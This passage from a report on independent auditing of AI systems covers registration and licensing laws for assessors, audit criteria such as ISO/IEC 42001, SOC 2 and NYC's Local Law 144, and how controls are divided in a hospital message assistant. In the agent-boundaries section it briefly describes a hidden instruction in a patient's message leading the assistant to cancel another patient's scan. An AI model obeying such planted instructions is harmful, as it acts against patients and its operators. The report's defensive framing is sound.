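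CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the text of one of them. California's Government Operations Agency must open an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029, and from that day nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. If the hospital were in California, an audit that judged the assistant only against the hospital's contract would probably not be covered, but adding the state's medical privacy rules to the criteria would probably bring it under the definition.

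To register, an auditor must list its certifications and submit a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid. The law requires no exam or minimum experience. Each audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, but the agency would probably not find out that a team lacked them until someone complained. It can then investigate, strike the auditor off the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The agency can also adopt further standards of competence, which could make the registry more demanding.

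The independence duties are stricter than those of the Illinois Act in some ways. Auditors may not evaluate anything they materially designed, built or operated for the client, so the consultancy that set up the phone-number lookup could not evaluate it. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit. A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for what the audit covers. If the former safety engineer left eight months ago, her new firm could not assign her to an audit of the laboratory's safety framework, but it could assign a former colleague who had only run the payroll.

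Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final text omitted this rule, so an auditor can open job talks with a laboratory immediately after giving it a favourable report. The law therefore does little to stop the prospect of a job from influencing an auditor's findings.

Licensed accountants must register too, but the law deems them to meet the independence duties and the requirements for a report's contents if they follow their own profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates any violations. This arrangement reasonably spares accountants a second set of overlapping rules, but it also lets them meet the requirement for specialised expertise by following professional standards whose general rule on competence long predates audits of language models.

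The other law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), comes closer to testing expertise. By 1 January 2028 the same agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show its qualifications and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. These organisations may charge market rates, but their fees must not depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending them for reasons such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

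The scheme takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. California therefore examines assessors' expertise closely only where developers can choose whether to hire an assessor. Earlier drafts gave developers a strong reason to take part. In one version, certification of a model gave its developer a defence in injury lawsuits, and a later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is better for people injured by a model that received a lenient audit, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer.

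### Whether assessors should need a licence

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a registry without standards would create distrust. The objection has some force, because AB 1405 requires auditors to display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits but puts the statement that registration is not an endorsement on the agency's website. A buyer who sees only the advertisement could easily mistake the number for a mark of quality.

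Even a bare registry is useful, though mostly to people who already suspect a problem. It puts each auditor's methods on record and gives employees and clients somewhere to report misconduct. Registered auditors must also keep their supporting documents for ten years, so an investigator could check years later whether a test took place.

In Illinois, industry groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress argued that an audit requirement was premature because certified auditors, methods and settled safety standards didn't exist yet. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this argument weak, partly because the requirement doesn't take effect until 2028. The argument is also circular, since few people will train as auditors if nobody is required to hire them.

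The Malackowskis make a historical case for building the profession now. Underwriters Laboratories began in Chicago in 1894, when an insurance investigator started testing electrical equipment that was burning down buildings. Decades earlier, the Chicago Board of Trade had graded grain so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. But in their account, a profession forms after people find a way to measure something. AI auditing still lacks that measurement, so the history also gives some support to the industry groups.

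The same dispute appears in the federal proposals, none of which is law. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed in July. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, under rules much like those in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, who would report at least every six months.

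Before granting a licence, the department must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry as a whole and examine its staff's technical qualifications. An applicant might need some former laboratory staff to show expertise, but could fail on independence if it hired only them. The department could revoke a licence when new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete, which partly addresses the worry that licensing would lock in immature methods. It could also order a further assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity might attract firms to risky work, but it removes one reason to avoid careless reports.

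Anthropic has taken different positions on how evaluators should be qualified and chosen. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework it has promoted since June 2026, called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. It also proposed a system for rating and assigning them so that developers couldn't shop for the most lenient, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is looser. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that laboratories could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department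 could never set standards for them.

| Scheme | Who must hire an assessor | Check on the assessor's competence |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (law) | Nobody | Registration, with methods on file |
| SB 813 (law) | Nobody | Designation by the state |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Large developers | The developer must choose someone competent |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (bill) | The largest developers | Federal licence |
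| Anthropic's draft (leaked) | Frontier laboratories | Self-certification |

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors under Anthropic's draft bill to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wants in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

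Bullock's prediction is plausible, but licensing would solve only part of the problem. A licence keeps out people who can't do the work, but Gujarat's auditors also had formal qualifications. A laboratory could still pick the most lenient licensed firm. Anthropic's earlier idea of assigning evaluators would address that problem.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation with five elements, including testing and auditing, and embedding evaluators in laboratories with employee-like access. Anthropic has already begun working with some embedded evaluators. The practice might ease the shortage of experts, because evaluators would learn how current models and tools work without having to take a job at the laboratory. But working alongside engineers for a year would make familiarity a greater threat to evaluators' independence than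 annual visits do.

Governments could instead do the work themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this could be faster than building a private profession from scratch, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. Government assessors wouldn't depend on a laboratory for repeat business, though the laboratory could still hire them away. Government assessment makes sense for a handful of laboratories, but hardly for the many companies that build products on their models.

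### Choosing an assessor for the hospital's assistant

None of these schemes can yet help the application company choose an assessor, so the company has to judge competence itself. Suppose it receives three bids. The first is from an accounting firm with a long record of SOC 2 work, and the second is from a five-person company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The third is from the consultancy that set up the phone-number lookup. The company should reject this bid outright because the consultancy would be reviewing its own work.

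The company and the hospital should first agree on what the assessor must be able to find. The team needs someone who can attack the assistant through patient messages, someone who can trace a record lookup through the platform, an auditor who can sample a year of approvals, and a doctor or nurse to judge the clinical drafts. Experience with biological-weapons tests is impressive but has little bearing on this job. A firm may win the work on a partner's 20 years of experience and then send two recent graduates, so the bids should name the people who will do the work and state their hours, and the contract should require the company's consent to any replacement.

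Neither remaining bidder has all these skills. The accounting firm could lead and hire the smaller company to carry out the attacks, or the reverse. One firm should take responsibility for the whole report, as the FRONTIER Act would require of a licensed verifier that subcontracts. If each firm answered only for its own part, a fault like the shared phones could again be missed because neither was responsible for it.

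The company should ask each bidder for two redacted reports from past audits of assistants that can open records or take actions. At least one should contain serious findings, because a bidder that has never found anything serious probably didn't look hard, although it may have had excellent clients. The company should compare the two reports for signs of a template and ask a former client what changed because of the audit.

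A practical trial would show more about a bidder's competence than any report. The company could set up a copy of the assistant with invented patients, leave the phone-number lookup in place, add a few other faults, and pay each bidder for two days of testing. It probably shouldn't hire a bidder that never asks how the assistant identifies a patient, though one that misses the problem with shared phones might just have been unlucky.

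Every named person and firm should then disclose shares, recent employment, consulting, discussions about future jobs, and referral fees. The disclosures should cover the hospital, the application company, the platform company, the laboratory and the cloud company, because a finding could embarrass any of them. Suppose the small company's best attacker left the laboratory 14 months ago and still owns shares in it. California's 12-month rule wouldn't exclude her, especially since the laboratory isn't the client. But if the assistant gives unsafe advice, she has a reason to blame the application company's instructions instead of the model. She could sell the shares, or a colleague could decide which party caused each fault.

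A board member or a compliance officer with no sales target should sign the engagement letter for the application company, and the person who will sign the report should sign for the assessor. The hospital should approve the scope in writing. The letter should fix the fee and the payment dates, whatever the findings and whether or not the hospital renews, and let the assessor send the report directly to the hospital. If the company dismisses the assessor early, the letter should require both sides to tell the hospital why. American listed companies already have to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one.

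Somebody also has to check the assessor. The accounting firm can show its latest peer review, and a certification body can show its accreditation, but the five-person company may have no outside supervision. The FRONTIER Act's reproduction orders would not cover a message assistant, but the hospital could arrange a similar check. After the report is finished, it could choose a tenth of the tests and have another firm repeat them on the same version of the assistant. The assessor should know about this from the start and should have to keep its test messages and logs in a form that lets an outsider rerun the tests.

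## The criteria an AI system is audited against

Even an independent and competent assessor can report only whether a service meets the criteria. If the criteria for the hospital's assistant covered only staff training and password rules, an assessor could check every item honestly and issue a clean report while the assistant kept opening the wrong patients' records. The hospital therefore needs to know which criteria the assessor used.

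Criteria for AI audits fall into roughly four kinds, although many schemes mix them:

| Kind of criteria | Where they appear | What they might require in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | The application company assesses how the assistant could harm patients |
| Security controls | SOC 2, STAR for AI | Only authorised people and software can open patient records |
| Measured outcomes | New York City's Local Law 144 | The assessor measures how often the assistant opens the wrong record |
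| The company's own promises | The Illinois Act | A nurse reads every clinical reply, as the company's website promises |

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and act on the results. The organisation must also audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing before release and event logs. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving any out.

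Because the standard concerns management and not a model's behaviour, it sets no maximum rate of wrong answers. Each organisation decides which risks it will accept, so two certified companies could tolerate very different error rates.

At the application company, an auditor would ask for the assessment of the assistant's effects on patients and check who approved it. The auditor might follow a few releases from design to launch to see whether staff ran the tests the company's procedures require. A careful auditor could notice that the assessment never considers mistaken identity. But if the assessment records the phone-number lookup as a low risk and a manager has signed it, the paperwork is in order. The auditor doesn't have to message the assistant from a shared phone or test whether its advice about antihistamines is sound.

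The company also decides which of its activities the management system covers. It could certify the part of its business that makes appointment reminders, then show the certificate to a hospital that is buying the message assistant. The hospital can catch this by reading the scope statement on the certificate.

Still, a management standard covers what tests can miss, because a test result describes only one version of the assistant and the company may release another next month. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company that finds a fault to look for its cause and check whether similar faults exist elsewhere. After finding the problem with shared phones, the company should therefore check whether any of its products look patients up by email address, since some couples share those too.

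### SOC 2

For a SOC 2 report, the company describes its own system and chooses its own controls. The accountant judges them against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory in practice, and the company chooses whether to include the others.

The criteria are general because they have to suit a payroll service as well as a hospital assistant. One of them requires a company to restrict access to protected information but lets the company choose how. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion as a guide, and a company need not address all of them. The criteria set no baseline for AI, such as a compulsory test for hidden instructions or record of which model version wrote each reply. If a company adds controls like these to its description, the accountant will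 examine them, but a competitor that leaves them out can get an equally clean opinion. Because companies choose their own controls, their reports should vary as much as the companies do, which is partly why identical reports look suspicious.

For the hospital's assistant, the accountant might check whether former employees lost their access promptly, whether managers approved changes to the software, and whether the company investigated security incidents. The decision to look patients up by phone number could pass if sampled, because a manager had approved it. Opening the wrong record might not count as unauthorised access, since the assistant had permission to open any patient's record.

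A report that covers processing integrity, meaning whether a system processes data completely and accurately, would be more likely to help the hospital. If the application company had listed a control for matching each message to the right patient, the accountant would have had to test it. A company that chose only security and availability would avoid that test. The hospital should therefore ask which categories the report covers and read the list of controls.

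### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme comes closer to an AI baseline because it uses criteria from the AI Controls Matrix. In *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (2025), Catteddu, the Alliance's chief technology officer, lists nine categories of threat that the matrix addresses, including data poisoning, the disclosure of sensitive data, and insecure apps and plugins.

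If the Level 1 self-assessment asked whether the application company restricts which records the assistant can open, the company could truthfully answer yes, because of the platform's rule. The rule fails only when the lookup returns the wrong patient, and Level 1 doesn't require an outsider to test for that. The hospital can still compare the company's answers with another vendor's answers to the same questions, and ask for evidence where an answer lacks detail.

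At Level 2, the outside assessor would examine the platform's settings and logs and might well ask how the assistant decides whose record to open. But a control objective usually doesn't limit how often a control may fail. An assessor who found three wrong records in 200 conversations would have to decide whether the control had failed or the errors were tolerable.

Bad medical advice also doesn't clearly fit any of the nine threats, so a model that drafts unsafe replies might do well at both levels. Catteddu expects STAR for AI to become "the definitive mark of trustworthy AI services". That seems too ambitious for a programme so centred on security, since his own description of a trustworthy service includes reliable performance and fairness across different populations.

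The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) comes with a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can use some of the same evidence for both. The mapping links similar requirements, but a company that meets one does not necessarily meet the other.

### Measured outcomes

An assessor can measure how often things go wrong instead of asking how a company manages a risk. This kind of criterion needs a measure, a set of cases and, for a pass-or-fail result, a limit. For example, the hospital's contract could allow the assistant to open the wrong record in at most one conversation in 1,000. The three errors in 200 conversations come to 1.5%, or 15 times that limit.

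An audit needs many cases to show that errors are rare. If the true error rate were 1.5%, a random sample of 200 conversations would contain no errors about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, an assessor would need about 3,000 random conversations with no errors. If a contract sets a limit that strict but pays for only 200 conversations, the audit can't show that the assistant meets it.

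Measuring outcomes would expose the shared-phone fault even if nobody suspected phone numbers. But the assessor would learn only about the outcomes someone had chosen to measure. If the audit measured only whether the assistant opened the right record, it would miss dangerous advice about the record's contents.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The best-known law that requires an outcome measurement is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also post the results on their websites and notify applicants that the tools are in use.

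The central measure is the *impact ratio*. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool accepts. Then:

> impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The comparison must cover sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two.

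Suppose the hospital is in New York and uses a separate tool to screen 400 applicants for clerical jobs. The results, limited to two racial groups for simplicity, are:

| Group | Applicants | Accepted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

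The tool accepts 45% of men and 42.5% of women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.94. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.94. Both ratios are close to parity, but the tool accepts Black women at a much lower rate than any other group. Assessors can see this only if they compare groups by race and sex together.

American employment lawyers often use the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80 calls for a closer look. Black women's ratio, 0.70, is below this line. But as *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out, Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so the hospital could post the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and the posted figure might give a rejected applicant grounds for a complaint.

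The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a tool that accepted applicants by coin toss would probably score close to 1.00 for every large group. The required calculations don't cover age, disability or people who never applied. An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so a good overall ratio could hide a poor one at the hospital. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), which draws on published audits and on building software for these audits, lists demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the issues that other cities should consider.

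Even with a fixed formula, the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

### How many employers posted audits

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

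The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have sent notices by email, and many others could have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If the hospital gave the tool's score a weight of 30% and an interview 40%, it would need no audit, but another hospital with the same tool could give the score 50% and need one. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is simply not covered by it.

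The published results are also hard to generalise from. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may really have produced so little disparity, but employers could also have kept audits private when they disliked the results.

The New York State Comptroller later audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit, released in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same 32 companies where the department had found one problem (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

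The two sets of reviewers apparently examined the same companies under the same law, so the criteria alone can't explain the difference. The department also had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter that 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. The students had earlier had the same problem.

The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 the department had more money and staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits but won't change what auditors measure.

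### A company's own promises

An assessor can also audit a company against its own public statements. The Illinois Act takes this approach to large laboratories' safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims about their models' capabilities and safeguards.

Suppose the application company's website promises that a nurse reads every clinical reply before it goes out. An assessor could sample those replies, check that each was approved, and look at how long each draft was on the nurse's screen. An approval two seconds after a long draft appeared would be good evidence that nobody had read it. If the website also promised that the assistant opens only the sender's record, the three wrong-record conversations would break that promise. But if the website said only that the company "takes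 privacy seriously", no evidence could show a failure.

A company that expects to be audited against its own promises has a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. The Illinois legislature limited this by listing subjects that a laboratory's framework must cover, although the laboratory still decides how demanding its commitments are. When a promise is precise, the audit can be very effective, because the company can hardly complain that a requirement it set for itself is unreasonable.

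### Whether fixed criteria lead to box-ticking

Critics often object that companies can learn to satisfy fixed criteria without becoming any safer. For example, if a hiring tool accepts 50 of 100 women and 39 of 100 men, the ratio for men is 0.78, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The vendor could raise the ratio to 0.82 by adjusting the tool to accept two more men, without finding out why it had rated men lower. Wright and colleagues note that employers and developers have strong incentives to aim for 0.80, even though Local Law 144 doesn't require it.

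Fixed criteria also go out of date. A checklist written when chatbots only answered questions would not cover how an assistant chooses which medical record to open. An assessor paid to complete the checklist has little reason to test anything else, and a company with a clean report may stop looking for other problems.

The usual argument for common criteria is that audits can't be compared without them. A hospital choosing between two AI assistants, for example, might find that one vendor's assessor reports 98% accuracy on questions about opening hours, while the other's reports 91% on questions about drug interactions. The second assistant may well be better, but the hospital can't tell from these figures. If assessors choose their own criteria for each job, the company that hires them can also steer them towards easy ones.

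Shared criteria can also save work. *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology* (Jaeger, 2026) reports the launch of the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, a voluntary body that aims to simplify how financial firms assess their technology suppliers. Hospitals could do something similar, since many will want to ask the same vendors the same questions.

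The reply justifies some fixed criteria, but not relying on them alone. An audit could include a common set of measurements and also reserve time for the assessor to look for faults not on the list. That search has to be compulsory. Under Local Law 144, an auditor may examine other features of a hiring tool but doesn't have to, and an employer is unlikely to pay for extra work that could only reveal problems.

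*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a scoring guide that rates both the process behind an AI system and the quality of the outcomes. Rating these separately would make it harder for a company to use excellent paperwork to make up for poor results.

Another safeguard is to have assessors with different expertise examine the same system. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks frontier AI companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. Hiring several organisations would be too expensive for one message assistant, but a hospital could still ask the assessment team to include any internal disagreement in its report.

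### Writing criteria for the hospital's assistant

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of assessment could miss the most consequential ways harm arises, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites Local Law 144 as a measure that appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The hospital can check its draft criteria against all three failures.

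The hospital and the application company should trace what happens to a message before they choose a standard, so that they don't miss an important cause of harm. The assistant identifies the patient, opens a record, reads text that a stranger may have written, and drafts a reply that a tired nurse may approve too quickly. Each step needs at least one criterion. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 are useful for access rights and change management, but neither sets a limit on wrong-record lookups or unsafe advice, so the hospital has to write those limits itself.

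Patients and nurses can help identify the harms that matter most. A teenager who shares a phone with a parent would probably mind a wrong-record lookup much more if it involved a pregnancy test than if it involved the date of an eye examination, but an engineer might treat the two mistakes as equal. The criteria could allow a small number of errors in appointment replies and none in a test set of sensitive records.

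The third failure depends mostly on how the contract lets the application company use a clean report. The company might want a clause that makes a clean report proof that it took reasonable care. The hospital should refuse, because passing an audit that never tested for misdirected results does not help a patient whose results went to a relative.

If the hospital can add only one requirement to the usual certificates, that requirement should probably be a limit on how often the system looks up the wrong record, as measured in testing. The test cases should include both shared phones and numbers that a phone company has reassigned from a patient to a stranger.

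## How controls are divided among model, orchestration, application and customer parties

A limit on lookups that return the wrong record has little effect unless someone is responsible for meeting it. The hospital can hold the application company to the limit by contract, but the platform company runs the lookup, and the hospital's own staff can change which details the lookup uses. An assessor who finds that the limit was exceeded needs to know who was responsible.

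Dividing controls among the parties means asking who can operate each control, who answers for it if it fails, and whose assessor tests it. The answers can all differ. The platform company's software logs every record the assistant opens, and no other party could do this. The application company answers for the log because it promised the hospital a complete one. But the hospital's assessor may be best placed to test it, since she can send messages through the patient portal and check whether each lookup appears in the log.

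Who answers for a control also depends on who is complaining. If the log is incomplete, a patient will complain to the hospital, which can complain to the application company, which can in turn complain to the platform company. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project at the standards body OASIS, describes a real example. An airline's chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement policy, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay the customer $812.02. Any claim the airline had against the chatbot's builder was a separate matter that didn't involve the customer.

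An *owned* control has one party responsible for all of it. A *shared* control has two or more parties, each responsible for a stated part. The nurse's check is shared because the application company is responsible for holding back clinical replies and the hospital is responsible for the nurses who read them. An *unowned* control has no responsible party, even if several parties could operate it. Shared controls easily become unowned. If a contract says only that patient privacy is "a shared responsibility", each party can assume that the others are protecting it.

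### The boundary and the inventory

Dividing up a system's controls requires knowing what the system contains. The *boundary* separates the components that an audit covers from everything else. The audited company sets it out in a *system description*, which traces the data through the service and names the party that runs each part. For the assistant, the description would trace a message from the portal to the application, through the platform to the laboratory's model, into the record system, and back to the patient or a nurse's screen. A description that covered only the application company's own software would leave out the lookup.

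The description is based on an *inventory* of the AI service's components, which needs to include at least its models, prompts, data sources, tools and accounts. The prompts here are the standing instructions the application sends to the model with each message. The accounts are the logins the tools use, and they are easy to forget. For example, the assistant might open records through an account that engineers created during installation and that still has permission to delete appointments.

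A missing item does more damage than a badly described one, because the assessor won't test it. Suppose the application company lists only the laboratory's model, but an engineer has since added a small free model that determines which replies skip the nurse by sorting messages into clinical and administrative ones.

An assessor who only confirms that each inventory entry exists will never find the sorting model, because it isn't in the inventory. She has to start from records that the company keeps for other reasons and check that each item in them is on the list. For a model provider, the Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor take the inventory from the model registry, a catalogue of model versions, and compare it with the logs of training jobs and the systems that deploy models. For an application provider, it suggests comparing the list of AI features with the source code, release notes,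 marketing material and customer-support articles. Marketing material is a good source because companies usually advertise their AI features. The sorting model would probably not be advertised, but it should appear in the deployment records.

These comparisons can miss an engineer who calls another firm's model directly, because the call can leave nothing in the registry or the deployment records. The other firm would still send a bill, and CoSAI recommends tracking departmental spending and subscriptions, along with monitoring network traffic, to find unapproved AI tools. The hospital needs both, because a receptionist who pastes patients' messages into a free chatbot generates no bill. No supplier's assessor would find out either, so the Cloud Security Alliance has the customer's auditor check whether the customer has a process for detecting unapproved AI tools.

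### What the yearly audit covers for each party

The sentence that requires an independent assessment, A&A-02, is the same for every party. The audit steps that the Cloud Security Alliance has written under it are not:

| Party | What the audit should cover | A question for the assessor in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training environments, data pipelines and the infrastructure that delivers the model | Who could have altered the training data? |
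| Orchestration provider | Whole workflows, data flows, service agreements and risks from other companies' components | What does the assistant do when the record system fails to respond? |
| Application provider | User-facing and back-end parts, including data processing and connections to other software | Does the nurse's screen show which record the assistant used? |
| AI customer | Its own settings, its own use of AI and its management of suppliers | Who approved the list of replies that skip the nurse? |

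Some of the orchestration provider's most important controls are missing from this table because they fall under neighbouring requirements. A platform company must keep data separate between its *tenants*, the customers that share its systems. The Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor check policies on tenant isolation under A&A-01, the control for audit policy. Its implementation guidance also places deployment infrastructure and scaling under A&A-01, and makes isolation a priority for risk-based planning under A&A-03. An assessor who read only A&A-02 could follow every workflow in the hospital's service without checking whether another hospital's patient records could appear in it. When the platform scales up by starting extra copies of its software to handle a rush of messages, each copy needs the same isolation rules as the original.

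The steps also differ in how much they add to an ordinary security audit. For the application company, the Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor obtain existing reports, such as a SOC 2 report, and check whether they covered AI-specific risks. It also wants a separate security audit of the cloud hosting. It is stricter about independence for orchestration providers, whose assessors must have no ties to any component vendor. An assessor who owned shares in the laboratory could not audit the platform company either. At the hospital, the Cloud Security Alliance wants a board committee or similar body to oversee the assessment, so that the people who run the assistant can't control the assessment.

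### Agent boundaries

An AI *agent* is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The hospital's assistant is a limited agent that opens records and sends some replies by itself. The full text of the matrix's control for agents, AIS-11, is "Establish security boundaries for agents." These boundaries limit what an agent may do, and each party has a different part in setting them.

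At the laboratory, the auditor first checks whether the model can plan actions and call tools. If it can, the Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor examine the model's refusals and output filters, and confirm that the laboratory has told downstream companies about the limits on using the model as an agent. The laboratory should also watch for signs of misuse, such as repeated attempts to override the model's instructions.

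The platform company's controls are the most technical. The Cloud Security Alliance expects a central record of which systems each agent may reach. Each access token, the digital key an agent uses, should belong to only one agent, and the platform should limit how often an agent can use a tool. The auditor also simulates a misbehaving agent to see whether the platform company can freeze it.

At the application company, the auditor asks for a list of each agent's roles, the interfaces it can call and the actions it may take. The Cloud Security Alliance then has the auditor check whether software enforces these limits and whether a person has to confirm actions in sensitive areas. The Alliance expects the hospital to have a policy on agents, train its staff, assess the risks before approving an agent, and monitor how employees use it.

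Good audit results at each company don't guarantee that their access limits match. Suppose the application company's list lets the assistant read the calendar but not change it, while the platform company has issued a token that allows both. The application company's auditor finds a clear list and sees that the company's own software never sends a cancellation. The platform company's auditor finds that the token belongs to one agent, as it should. A hidden instruction in a patient's message might still get the assistant to use the token to cancel someone else's scan. To catch this, somebody has to compare the list with the token's permissions. An end-to-end assessment of the platform should include that comparison, but the parties would be wise to make it a separate control.

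### Ten controls in the hospital's service

The table below divides ten of the assistant's controls among the four parties. The *owner* answers to the other parties for the control. A *contributor* operates part of it or supplies something it needs. The *tester* is the party whose assessor tests it. The cloud company has no column because its controls, such as locked buildings and working disks, support all the other controls.

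| Control | Laboratory | Platform company | Application company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep tampered data out of the model's training | Owner, tester | – | – | – |
| Train the model to ignore commands inside patients' messages | Owner, tester | – | Contributor | – |
| Keep each hospital's data separate | – | Owner, tester | Contributor | – |
| Limit the assistant to one record per message | – | Owner, tester | Contributor | – |
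| Screen messages for hidden instructions | – | Contributor | Owner, tester | – |
| Log every record the assistant opens | – | Contributor | Owner | Tester |
| Hold clinical replies until a nurse approves them | – | – | Owner, tester | Contributor |
| Make sure nurses read drafts before approving them | – | – | Contributor | Owner, tester |
| Restrict who can change the assistant's settings | – | – | Contributor | Owner, tester |
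| Confirm that the details used for a lookup identify one patient | – | Contributor | Contributor | Contributor |

The nurse's check is split into two rows so that each part has one owner. The parts can fail separately, since the software might hold every clinical reply for review while a tired nurse approves them all unread. The application company contributes to the nurses' part by recording how long each draft was on the screen.

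The laboratory owns the first two controls, and the hospital can reach it only through the application company, which may have little influence over the laboratory.

The last control would have prevented the shared-phone fault, but three parties contribute to it and nobody owns or tests it. Each party could have noticed the problem, and each could reasonably think it had done its own job.

A table compiled by asking each company to list its controls would probably lack this row, because no company would have claimed it. To find it, someone has to start with what could go wrong and then look for an owner. The hospital has the strongest reason to do this, since it would have to explain the failure to patients.

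The application company should probably own the control, because it chose the default and can change it for every hospital it serves. There is a case for the hospital owning it, because the hospital can see its own patients' records and knows its own settings, but if 40 hospitals use the assistant, each would have to discover the problem for itself. The hospital can supply cases in which patients share a number, and the application company's assessor should test the lookup with the hospital's actual settings.

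### Schemes that divide by layer

Cloud computing caused similar confusion when companies first moved their systems to rented computers. They didn't know whether they or the provider was responsible for a breach, and it turned out that both were, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). Providers secure the infrastructure, while customers secure their own data, identities, settings and applications. How much a customer has to secure depends on the type of service. Customers that rent bare infrastructure have the most to secure, those that rent a development platform have less, and those that buy finished software have the least.

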